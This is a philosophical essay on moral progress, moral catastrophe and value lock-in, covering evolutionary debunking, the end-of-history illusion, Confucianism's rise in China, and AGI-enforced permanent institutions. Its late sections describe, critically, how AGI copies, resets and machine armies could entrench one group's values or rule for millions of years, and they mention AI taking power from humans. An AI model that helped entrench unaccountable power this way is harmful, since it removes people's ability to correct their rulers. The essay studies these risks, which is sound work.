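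Evolutionary debunking arguments are a more serious threat to this criterion. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Richard Joyce compares this to a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief happens to be true, but someone who discovers that he holds it only because of the pill should stop relying on it until he finds other evidence.

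In 2006, Sharon Street argued that evolution's influence on our values poses a dilemma for moral realists. If selection pushed our values in directions unrelated to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up close to it. Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but there is a simpler explanation of why we have the values we do. Parents who care for their children, for example, have more surviving descendants, whether or not they ought to care. Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on our attitudes.

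David Enoch replies that survival is at least somewhat good, so natural selection, which favours survival, would tend to produce values that are roughly right. Critics object that he relies on one evolved belief to defend the others. He does, but we also have to rely on our eyesight when we check whether it is reliable.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that debunking affects some moral beliefs much more than others. Natural selection easily explains why people favour their relatives and their own group, but not why they believe a stranger's suffering matters as much as their own. If so, debunking undermines the older, narrower morality but leaves many modern changes intact. Sauer argues, however, that cultural evolution can explain modern concern for outsiders. A debunker could then challenge this concern too, by suggesting that it spread because the societies that had it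 traded more and grew richer.

The spread of a moral view is therefore poor evidence that the view is true. This is not a reason to return to older values, since their origins are equally suspicious.

### Using standards the society already has

If we can't compare a society's values with the truth, we might compare them with standards its members already accepted. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Michele Moody-Adams argues that moral progress in beliefs means understanding more deeply the concepts people already have, such as justice, and that progress in practices means living by that understanding. Newton, for example, had known the golden rule for decades before he applied it to the people in the hold of his ship.

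This answers part of the sceptic's challenge, because Newton's change was an improvement by a rule he already accepted when he was a captain. It also makes people in the past harder to excuse. Moody-Adams thinks many of them were guilty of "affected ignorance", choosing not to know what they could and should have known.

The weak point is that people can develop the same concept in opposite directions. Edith, the social worker who came to support sterilisation, thought she had come to understand compassion more deeply, because she now cared about preventing suffering as well as relieving it. The priest who argued with her thought compassion ruled sterilisation out. Each could say the other had misunderstood compassion, and the concept itself doesn't settle who is right. Some concepts are also better left undeveloped. A society with a caste system could come to understand ritual purity more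 thoroughly and treat its lowest caste worse as a result.

Philip Kitcher looks instead at the problems that moral rules are supposed to solve. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes morality as a kind of social technology that our ancestors developed because they lived in small groups and often failed to respond to one another's needs. On this view, a society can make progress by solving one moral problem after another without a final goal, just as doctors can get better at curing diseases without having any idea of perfect health.

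This leaves open who decides what counts as a problem or a solution. A planter in Jamaica might have said that the problem was rebellion and the solution was more soldiers. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher argues that people should decide these questions in a discussion that includes everyone affected and uses the best available information, with participants trying to find an outcome they could all live with. The people the planter enslaved would take part in such a discussion and would reject his solution, as Carrie Buck would reject Edith's.

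No large society has ever met Kitcher's conditions, so people have to guess how the ideal discussion would go. Their guesses will reflect their present values, much as guesses about an idealised self do. The conditions also contain moral judgements. Someone must decide whether chickens and future generations count as affected, and who should speak for them. A planter willing to look for an outcome his slaves could live with has already accepted most of what the abolitionists wanted him to accept. This limits the account's usefulness for convincing the planter, but it matters less if the aim is to describe what improvement is, since any account of moral progress has to include some moral content.

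### Leaving the content open

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell are mainly concerned with how much moral content a definition of progress should include. They think it is a mistake to define progress as conforming more closely to the norms people now believe are valid. People have often been wrong about morality, and psychologists keep finding biases that affect everyone, including the people now defining progress. A reformer in 1930 who defined progress partly as "fewer hereditary defects" would have made his own error part of the standard for judging other people's moral views.

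Their argument does not depend on moral realism. If moral facts exist independently of what people believe, nobody has good reason to think the present generation knows them all. If valid norms are instead the ones an ideal process of reasoning would produce, people can only estimate them, because nobody has ever carried out that process.

Buchanan and Powell therefore propose a pluralist and provisional account. It recognises several kinds of progress that do not reduce to one another, such as following valid norms more faithfully, acting from better motives, and no longer condemning things that never deserved condemnation. The account is provisional because any item on the list might turn out to be a mistake. They apply this to the loss of the old norm against unmarried women having children, a change that many people regard as an obvious gain. In an unjust society that gives poor mothers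 little help, they say, keeping the norm might turn out to have been better overall.

They also consider how progress comes about, and suggest that changes achieved without serious moral harm are better than those that required it. They contrast the American Civil War with the end of slavery in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless. That description is too generous to Britain, because the authorities executed more than 300 people after a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831.

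Buchanan and Powell raise an obvious objection to their own account, that its humility leaves it empty. If every item on the list may be wrong, it is hard to see how the list could show that anything was progress. The most useful part of their answer is that we should trust a moral judgement more if the people making it had good information, heard from the other side and did not live in circumstances known to distort judgement.

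Extreme inequality is one such circumstance. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter from a French aristocrat to her daughter, which Alexis de Tocqueville quoted. She writes as a loving grandmother, then mentions in passing that the authorities have tortured one of her neighbours to death for leading a tax protest and will hang others. She thinks this is a fine example that will teach people to respect their governors and not to throw stones into their gardens.

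Discrimination can also create evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps women out of all but the most basic schooling, few women will get the chance to show that they can do mathematics, and everyday experience will seem to confirm that they can't. People may need to remove some of the injustice before they can see that it was unjust. The same could be true of animals, since someone who has only seen pigs in bare crates has had little chance to find out what pigs can do.

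We can reply to the sceptic that, in real history, some centuries are better placed to judge than others because more of the people affected can read, testify and answer back. In the lottery, no century has this advantage. A better-placed society can still be wrong about some things, but its position is a reason to trust its judgement that isn't just its resemblance to the present.

### Does history lean towards improvement?

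Sauer defends the bolder claim that social change is biased towards moral improvement, though he admits that almost no intellectual wants to be associated with it. In his view, which he calls moral teleology, each generation passes on its norms through filters that tend to keep the better ones. He does not believe that history has a final destination or that progress is guaranteed.

Sauer describes several mechanisms of moral progress. As societies grow, people have to cooperate with more strangers, which pushes them to treat outsiders decently. Scientists discredit false beliefs about differences between groups. Some people try new ways of living, and others see that nothing terrible happens. Institutions such as courts and schools then preserve these changes, so progress can survive even if individuals are no wiser than earlier generations. Sauer compares moral values to headlights, which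 show only a short stretch of road but are enough for the whole journey, so people don't need to know where the changes will lead.

A filter keeps whatever spreads, and norms can spread because they are good, because they make a society richer, or because they help it conquer its neighbours. Universities, professional bodies and legislatures spread eugenics too. To show that the filters favour improvement, Sauer needs an independent list of improvements. His examples, such as equality and reduced discrimination, are ones most modern readers already endorse, and a eugenicist in 1930 could have made a similar argument with a different list.

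Sauer argues that we have no reason to think our judgements about progress are especially unreliable, and for some kinds of progress he is surely right. His broad notion of progress includes desirable changes in society as well as changes in people's moral views. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, whereas now the great majority survive. A visitor from a thousand years ago would be as pleased about that as we are, so this progress can't be an illusion produced by judging the past by present values. The sceptic's claim that progress is such an illusion has more force against changes the visitor would have hated, such as religious toleration or the acceptance of divorce.

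### Whether something was lost

Traditionalists may side with the visitor. One version of their argument is that customs contain knowledge that no individual has. Edmund Burke thought that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what many generations have learned. G. K. Chesterton gave the argument its best-known form in 1929. A reformer who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it should not remove it until he knows why somebody put it there.

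In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that modern moral language consists of fragments of older traditions. Words such as "duty" had a clear meaning in those traditions because people broadly agreed about what a human life was for. Without that agreement, he says, moral disputes never end, and each side suspects the other of simply asserting its will. If MacIntyre is right, a society could apply the word "rights" to more and more people and still understand morality less well than its ancestors did.

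Traditionalists are right that an account of progress will miss some losses if it counts only gains in freedom and equality. A society may become more tolerant and also less loyal, less grateful to the dead, and worse at looking after its old people. The history of eugenics also supports the traditionalists' case, since some of the firmest opponents of eugenics relied on old religious principles.

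On the other hand, people created many customs to exclude others. A reformer who asked why Virginia banned marriage between Black and white people would have found a clear answer, and it would have been a good reason to repeal the ban. The people who argue that a custom is wiser than it looks are usually the ones who benefit from it. Complaints of moral decline are also so common that they are weak evidence of it. Sauer mentions Assyrians complaining about the young 4,000 years ago. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, although people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality have stayed about the same for decades. Those surveys mostly concern everyday kindness and honesty, however, so they do not refute MacIntyre, who is worried about what people think morality is.

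### Could something terrible be happening now?

If moral progress is possible, it may be unfinished. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe only if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), happens on a very large scale (roughly a million or more victims a year), and is the shared responsibility of many members of society.

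His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things, such as waging needless wars, torturing prisoners or oppressing people because of their race, sex or religion. Many of those responsible acted in good faith. The Romans owned slaves and crucified people, but they thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they could not see how much more was needed. We are in much the same position, so we probably have serious blind spots too.

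Williams expects that the first generation to get everything right morally, if there ever is one, will have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first.

The inductive argument works only if past societies were wrong and not just different from us, and Williams says he is writing for moral realists. A commenter on *the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a LessWrong post that restates his case, grants that people in a hundred years may well condemn us but objects that there is "no one true reference frame" from which to judge. Someone who accepts this can still worry that we are failing by our own standards, as Newton was.

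A better objection is that most adults in a modern democracy can vote, publish and sue, while Roman slaves could not. These rights give adult citizens some protection against being wronged, but they do little for animals, foreigners, children or people not yet born. So the objection may be more useful for locating a possible catastrophe than for ruling one out.

Most of the candidates in Williams's second argument do concern such groups. If a human foetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States permits about a million murders a year. If pigs are only a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, slaughtering 100 million pigs a year, as the United States does, is as bad as killing a million people. If neither foetuses nor pigs matter, perhaps a million women a year accept life-changing burdens because their culture wrongly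 taught them that they should continue an accidental pregnancy. Williams also mentions prisoners, the global poor and future generations. His strangest candidate is the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate mind that spends its life taking orders from the first.

In many of these cases, being cautious isn't enough to keep us safe, because we can make serious errors in either direction. A country may fight too many foreign wars, or fight too few and leave people under a tyrant.

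### Ten questions at 95%

Nobody has to think that any particular candidate is likely. Suppose there are ten such questions, and that we have a 95% chance of being right about each. If the questions are independent, the chance of being right about all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

which leaves a 40% chance of at least one serious error. Williams uses fifteen questions, which raises the chance of error to 54%, and he thinks a complete list would be much longer.

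The questions are probably not independent. The same upbringing and the same newspapers shape our views on all of them, so if we are wrong about one, we may well be wrong about others. In the most extreme case, we are either right about everything or wrong about everything, and the chance of at least one error is only 5%. For a less extreme case, suppose there is a 90% chance that our moral judgement is basically sound, with a 2% chance of error on each question, and a 10% chance that it is unsound, with a 32% chance of error on each. The average is still 5% per question, and the chance of at least one error is

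0.9 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.68¹⁰) ≈ 0.26

So the chance falls from 40% to 26%. This is less comforting than it sounds, because the expected number of errors is the same and they are more likely to occur together.

Williams points out that dependence between errors can also raise the chance that we are making at least one, because some errors exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If each of the ten errors has a 5% chance and they all exclude one another, the chance of at least one is the sum of their probabilities, 50%. However the errors depend on each other, that chance must lie between 5% and 50%.

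Williams's argument depends more on the 95% figure than on the assumption that the questions are independent. At 99% per question, the chance of at least one error among ten independent questions is about 10%. Many people would say they are at least 99% sure that prisons or abortion laws are not a catastrophe, but a slaveholder would have said the same about slavery. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1977 that even on factual questions, people who say they are certain are wrong surprisingly often. We can't score people's moral confidence in a similar way, so 95% is a guess, and the argument is best read as showing how quickly small doubts add up.

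Moral error may have been shrinking, since a society that has abolished slavery, given women the vote and banned torture has presumably removed some of its worst mistakes. If this has cut the chance of error on each question from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of being wrong on at least one of ten questions falls to 22%. To get that below 5%, we would need to be about 99.5% reliable on every question.

New questions also keep arising. With twenty questions and a 2.5% chance of being wrong on each, the chance of being wrong on at least one is back to 40%. The same mistake can also do more harm as a society grows more powerful. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. If that is wrong, people have come to treat one another better while doing far more wrong to animals.

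### Mill on fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that people readily admit they could be wrong in general but hardly ever suspect that any particular opinion of theirs is mistaken. They also trust the opinions of their own age, although every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. Mill concluded that anyone who silences an opinion because they think it is false is claiming to be infallible.

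Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the most just and enlightened ruler of his time. Yet Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would destroy society. Mill argued that people who want to suppress a doctrine they consider dangerous should ask whether they are wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

An opponent can reply that governments have to act on their best judgement even though they may be mistaken, so they may ban opinions they judge harmful, just as they collect taxes and fight wars. Mill answers that we may act on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it. We may not assume that it is true in order to prevent such attempts, because surviving them is our only ground for confidence in it. So a society that bans criticism of its morality becomes less entitled to rely on it, even if the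 morality is correct.

Open discussion does not guarantee that people will find their mistakes. Eugenics spread in countries with a free press, and Mill himself called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. In the same book, Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improves them. He did not suspect that opinion, even though he understood human fallibility well.

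### Expecting to stay the same

Psychologists have looked for something similar in how people think about their own future. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most were recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of those volunteers were women. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten values, such as security and success, were to them now. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to answer in ten years.

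The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was much wider for values than for personality (standardised effects of 0.46 and 0.14). It narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have only just become the person they will remain.

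They also tested whether the illusion could cost people money. In a separate survey of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. A second group would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thinks the comparison is unfair, because the second group may have heard the band's later albums.

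Jarrett's main criticism is that the researchers did not follow anyone over time, so people may predict future change well and exaggerate past change. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this with data on 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two sets of scores agreed at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. But the Americans took a different test from the one used in that sample, and the researchers had no such check for values.

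Jarrett also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Lena rates security at 5 and thinks it equally likely that she will rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero, although she is sure that her rating will move by two points. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided most of this problem in another survey by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". They still found the gap, but again they did not ask this question about values.

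Later researchers did follow people over time, with mixed results. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) studied 2,390 American adults who rated their life satisfaction, predicted what it would be in ten years, and rated it again about nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much.

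Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that the average hides what happens to individuals, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper can stay steady while every lift is moving. In their analysis of the same survey, people's satisfaction changed more, on average, than they had predicted. In a rejoinder, *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found the same when they ignored the direction of change, with people predicting an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experiencing one of 0.97. But direction also matters, and adults under 60 had mostly expected more improvement than they got.

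Life satisfaction is not a value, so the most relevant study is a smaller one that measured values as well as personality. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. Participants underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had already changed. The difference between predicted and remembered change, which the 2013 study had relied on, was small by comparison. People mainly failed to foresee changes for the worse. In the first group, participants whose personality scores fell, by an average of 12 points out of 100, had expected them to rise by nearly 4. Similarly, people who came to care less about their values had tended not to expect it.

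Some of this apparent change may be noise. People's answers vary a little from day to day, which adds to the change researchers measure between two surveys but not to a prediction made in one sitting. One measure, a ten-question personality test, did not fit the general pattern. This may be significant because the test was more consistent than the five-question version when people took each of them twice, two weeks apart.

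People who expect to change less in future than they did in the past may also be partly right, since personality does become more stable with age. Participants in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* thought they had become more open and more extraverted but did not expect this to continue, which roughly matches what studies of personality over a lifetime find. Even so, most people seem to overestimate how fixed their personalities are. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents ranked personality among the least changeable. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more.

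The evidence for an end-of-history illusion about values is suggestive but thin, and it concerns individuals. In 2013, Jarrett raised the question of what people would predict about changes in human culture. That question matters more here, because a society can change a great deal as younger generations replace older ones, even if most adults keep their views.

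## How could a society's values become fixed for good?

So far, every generation has died and left the world to people who changed some of its values. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this could stop, perhaps within the lifetimes of people alive today. The values powerful people held at that point might then last for millions of years.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as a narrowing of the values that powerful actors might hold. Before lock-in, they might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

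Suppose ten ideologies each have a reasonable chance of guiding the world's strongest governments a thousand years from now. A war then leaves two of them in power, and the other eight have almost no chance of coming back. This counts as global value lock-in, even if the two remaining ideologies stay in conflict and millions of powerless people privately believe in the other eight. The definition applies however the outcome came about, whether through a dictator's whim or because a society has reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that this is a drawback.

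The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because how hard a change is depends on who is trying to make it. If a ruler designs successors who never want to alter his laws, it is unclear whether those successors are able to alter them.

MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he prefers the term in its title. "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can get out, but in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change their society and never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists would also leave out a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and slumps. An event can also shape the long-run future without fixing anything at the time. If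 the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, its system of government might still change many times, but the long-run future would probably be different than if China had dominated.

An effect is path-dependent if it could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. MacAskill focuses on path-dependent effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He is responding to the view that, unless humans go extinct, the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade.

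### How Confucianism won in China

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot but is hard to alter once it cools. One of his examples is China, where many schools of thought competed for the attention of rival states' rulers before 221 BCE. Confucians taught respect for parents and rulers. Their main rivals, the Mohists, thought people should care about others as much as about themselves. Legalists thought people were selfish and recommended heavy punishments and a powerful army. MacAskill thinks China's values could still have taken many forms in this period, known as the Hundred Schools of Thought, but had become hard to change by the Song dynasty, which began in 960 CE.

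The first attempt to fix China's values failed quickly. In 221 BCE the Legalist state of Qin conquered its last rival. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, its ruler took the title First Emperor and decreed that his successors should number themselves up to the ten-thousandth generation. In 213 BCE his government banned the private possession of many older texts, including those the Confucians taught from. Rebels overthrew the dynasty under his immediate successors, 15 years after the conquest. According to A Happier World, a video series that draws on MacAskill's book, Confucianism then became the new popular ideology, and every dynasty embraced it until the last one fell in 1912.

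Confucianism was out of favour when the Han dynasty began. Liu Bang, the peasant who founded the dynasty in 202 BCE, detested Confucians and once urinated into a scholar's ceremonial hat, according to Eno (2010), in *The Fortunes of Confucianism During the Early Han*. But his courtiers got drunk, argued about who deserved most honour and hacked at the palace pillars with their swords. Shusun Tong, a Confucian who had stopped wearing his scholar's robes to avoid annoying the emperor, offered to design a court ceremony that would keep them in order. He and about a hundred men practised it for over a month. The ceremony worked, and the emperor gave posts to Shusun Tong's students. Even so, the ban on private texts stayed in force until 191 BCE, and the court mostly favoured Huang-Lao, a school related to Daoism, until 135 BCE.

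Historians now doubt the traditional account, in which the decisive change came when Emperor Wu, who ruled from 141 to 87 BCE, made Confucianism the ideology of the state. In *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), Liang Cai argues that classical scholars were a small minority among Wu's senior officials. She counts 6 out of 77, compared with 24 out of 74 in the half-century after his death, though she used different criteria to identify scholars in the two periods. In her view, scholars were able to rise because a wave of accusations of black magic at court, which began in 91 BCE, brought down the noble families who had held most of the highest posts.

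Even 24 out of 74 is only a third. In *‘Confucian’ values and practices in Han China*, Loewe doubts that the Han empire was Confucian in the later sense. People rarely cited Confucius before about 50 BCE, and sacrifices to him were irregular throughout the dynasty. Loewe thinks a single system of thought may have governed politics, scholarship and family life only from the Tang dynasty (founded in 618 CE) onwards. By then, the wish to counter Buddhism gave rulers a new reason to encourage such a system.

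The Confucianism that prevailed had also absorbed ideas from some of its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy in Han Dynasty China* describes how Jia Yi, an early Han official, urged rulers to be humane mainly because the Qin had lost their subjects' obedience through cruelty. Earlier Confucians had cared more about humaneness as part of a person's moral development. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao calls the result "the Confucian-Legalist state".

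The historians' account supports part of MacAskill's claim. Chinese values did become harder to change, and if Cai is right, chance partly determined which values won. But the process took most of a thousand years, and the values that became fixed were a mixture that Confucius might not have recognised. They didn't stay fixed either. In 1905, after defeats by industrial powers, the Qing dynasty abolished the examinations in the Confucian classics that it had used to choose officials. The communist government suppressed Confucianism after 1949, though Confucianism is now reviving.

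In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical post on MacAskill's book, Schliesser (2022) adds that the time of the Hundred Schools is also known as the Warring States period. The schools could flourish in such numbers partly because no single state ruled China. He thinks anyone who wants values to stay open to change should look for institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity.

### What has kept values moving

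Rivals have ended many regimes that were meant to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Rivals can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology changes values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them.

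The importance of leaders' deaths is less clear. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession problems were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because so many lose power in other ways.

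Parents and teachers also pass on their values imperfectly, and small errors add up. Suppose a society has a 5% chance of losing a certain value in each generation. A thousand years is about 40 generations, so the chance that the value lasts that long is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

A million years is about 40,000 generations. For a value to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, the risk of losing it in each generation would have to be below about 1 in 58,000. It is hard to imagine schools and families passing on a value that reliably.

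### How machines could preserve a constitution

MacAskill thinks new technology could remove each of these sources of change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot.

The most detailed proposal involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to preserve its constitution for ever. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, gives the AGI control over armies and police forces made up of loyal machines, and stores copies of it in many places. If anyone suspects that the working systems have changed, the government can start up a stored copy of the original AGI and consult it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts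 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask about the American constitution. Written texts preserve much less, since people can still read the Bible but can't ask its authors what they would have thought about a new technology.

Keeping the copies accurate is the easiest part. Imagine that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong by the end of a year. Once a year, the system compares all the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

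3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With 15 copies, the risk is about 1 in 1.7 trillion, so the digit would almost certainly survive for a million years. An AGI would contain a vast number of digits, but every two extra copies cut the risk by a factor of more than 20, so a few dozen copies would be enough. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the government would spread them around the world.

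Error correction protects the stored digits, but a running AGI has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, give them the arguments in different orders and see whether they agree. This would catch disagreements like the one between the two Noras. Less-informed copies could also check that better-informed ones had not abandoned the original goal.

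These precautions would prevent moral learning as effectively as they prevented corruption. If John Newton's employers could have restored him before every voyage to the man he was in 1752, he would have kept trading slaves and never written his pamphlet. An institution that was very afraid of drift could also ban any philosophy or technology that might raise a question it had not already answered. Even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

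### Rulers who never die and subjects who never object

Much of the change in public opinion over long periods comes from cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones. This would stop if medicine greatly extended human lives or if people could copy their minds into computers, either of which might become possible. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. But people's views also change as they get older, so a ruler who lived for a thousand years might not keep the same values.

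People could make their values permanent by altering themselves. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, starting with those who exist as software. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. He might do this to prove his loyalty, or because his community expected it. MacAskill thinks respectable people might feel similar pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever their neighbours condemn. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep wanting it, would also have no motive to reverse the choice.

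Rulers could also design the next generation. Most future minds may be artificial, and their makers would decide what they wanted. Parents might one day be able to choose their children's desires too. A dictator would have little need to coerce subjects who had been sincerely devoted to him from the start of their existence. Their devotion would pass several of the usual tests of legitimate change, because nobody would have reversed their characters and they would wholeheartedly approve of their own desires. The same technology could fix values without a dictator, if ordinary parents all chose children who shared the moral views of their time.

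The remaining sources of change are rivals and inventions. A world government, or a country far stronger than all the others, would face no outside competition. Rival powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, and MacAskill thinks this might happen if different groups settled different star systems. New inventions would stop causing upheaval once people had discovered nearly everything discoverable.

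### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all this technology from the start. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can guarantee their power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

It only works if the government becomes safer over time. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. After 17 stages it would be more than a million years old, but its chance of getting that far would be only 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. Now suppose that the risk of losing power halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The chance of surviving every stage, however many there are, is

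0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

Nearly all the danger would then fall in the first three stages, which last 70 years in total. Opponents of such a government would therefore have their best chance early, when its hold on power might still look temporary.

The leaders might begin by keeping themselves in office, before deciding which values to fix, and add laws and doctrines later. MacAskill thinks the writers of the American constitution could turn out to have fixed some of their values for an extremely long time, if the United States is the first country to build superintelligent AI and then creates AGI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas.

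### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about whether it will happen. They claim that if AGI existed and most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up a stable institution, that institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are most confident about this timescale on Earth, because an institution that gave up growth and new technology would have little reason to change. They also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. But they allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise.

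They do offer one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the world enters a state it will never leave. The chance that this has happened is 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. This reasoning holds only if such states exist and the yearly chance doesn't fall toward zero. They reply that if the chance did vanish for good, that would mean something about the world had become stable.

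MacAskill argues that lasting path-dependence is fairly likely this century. He expects that AGI would speed up research, including AI research, so much that a small lead could make one country or alliance dominant. Its leaders would want to protect themselves during the upheaval, and longer lives would give them more to gain from keeping power. He also cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209, which killed about 200,000 members of the Cathar sect, and Stalin's Great Terror, which killed around a million people. These examples show that powerful people often try to eliminate rival beliefs. They are weaker evidence that anyone can do it permanently, because Stalin's state collapsed within 40 years of his death.

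MacAskill estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, which gives a variance of 2,500. If there is a one-third chance that this century settles which it will be, and otherwise nothing changes, the expected variance at the end of the century is about 1,667, a third lower. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

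### Every earlier attempt has failed

Sceptics can point out that rulers have always wanted to last for ever and none has succeeded. Finnveden and MacAskill both reply that past failures had particular causes, such as death and invasion, and that a world without those causes would be different. This reply is fair, but the roulette comparison makes it sound stronger than it is, because we know why a roulette ball stops but have no complete theory of why societies change. Finnveden and colleagues say their list of causes is not meant to be exhaustive.

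Schliesser thinks MacAskill overstates technology's role in fixing values. Writing helped ideas last, but it also let people express many more of them. He also objects that the argument for the feasibility of lock-in relies on the great powers agreeing to set up a permanent institution, which he considers utopian. His first point is a good reason to doubt that AGI alone would make values uniform. The second is less damaging, since agreement is only one route to lock-in. One country might become strong enough to act without anyone's consent, or several might each fix their own values.

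### Would the machines keep their goals?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal beings would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Similarly, software doesn't age, but it still stops working properly over time. He also thinks a takeover by a single power is unlikely, because immortal beings could go on competing with one another.

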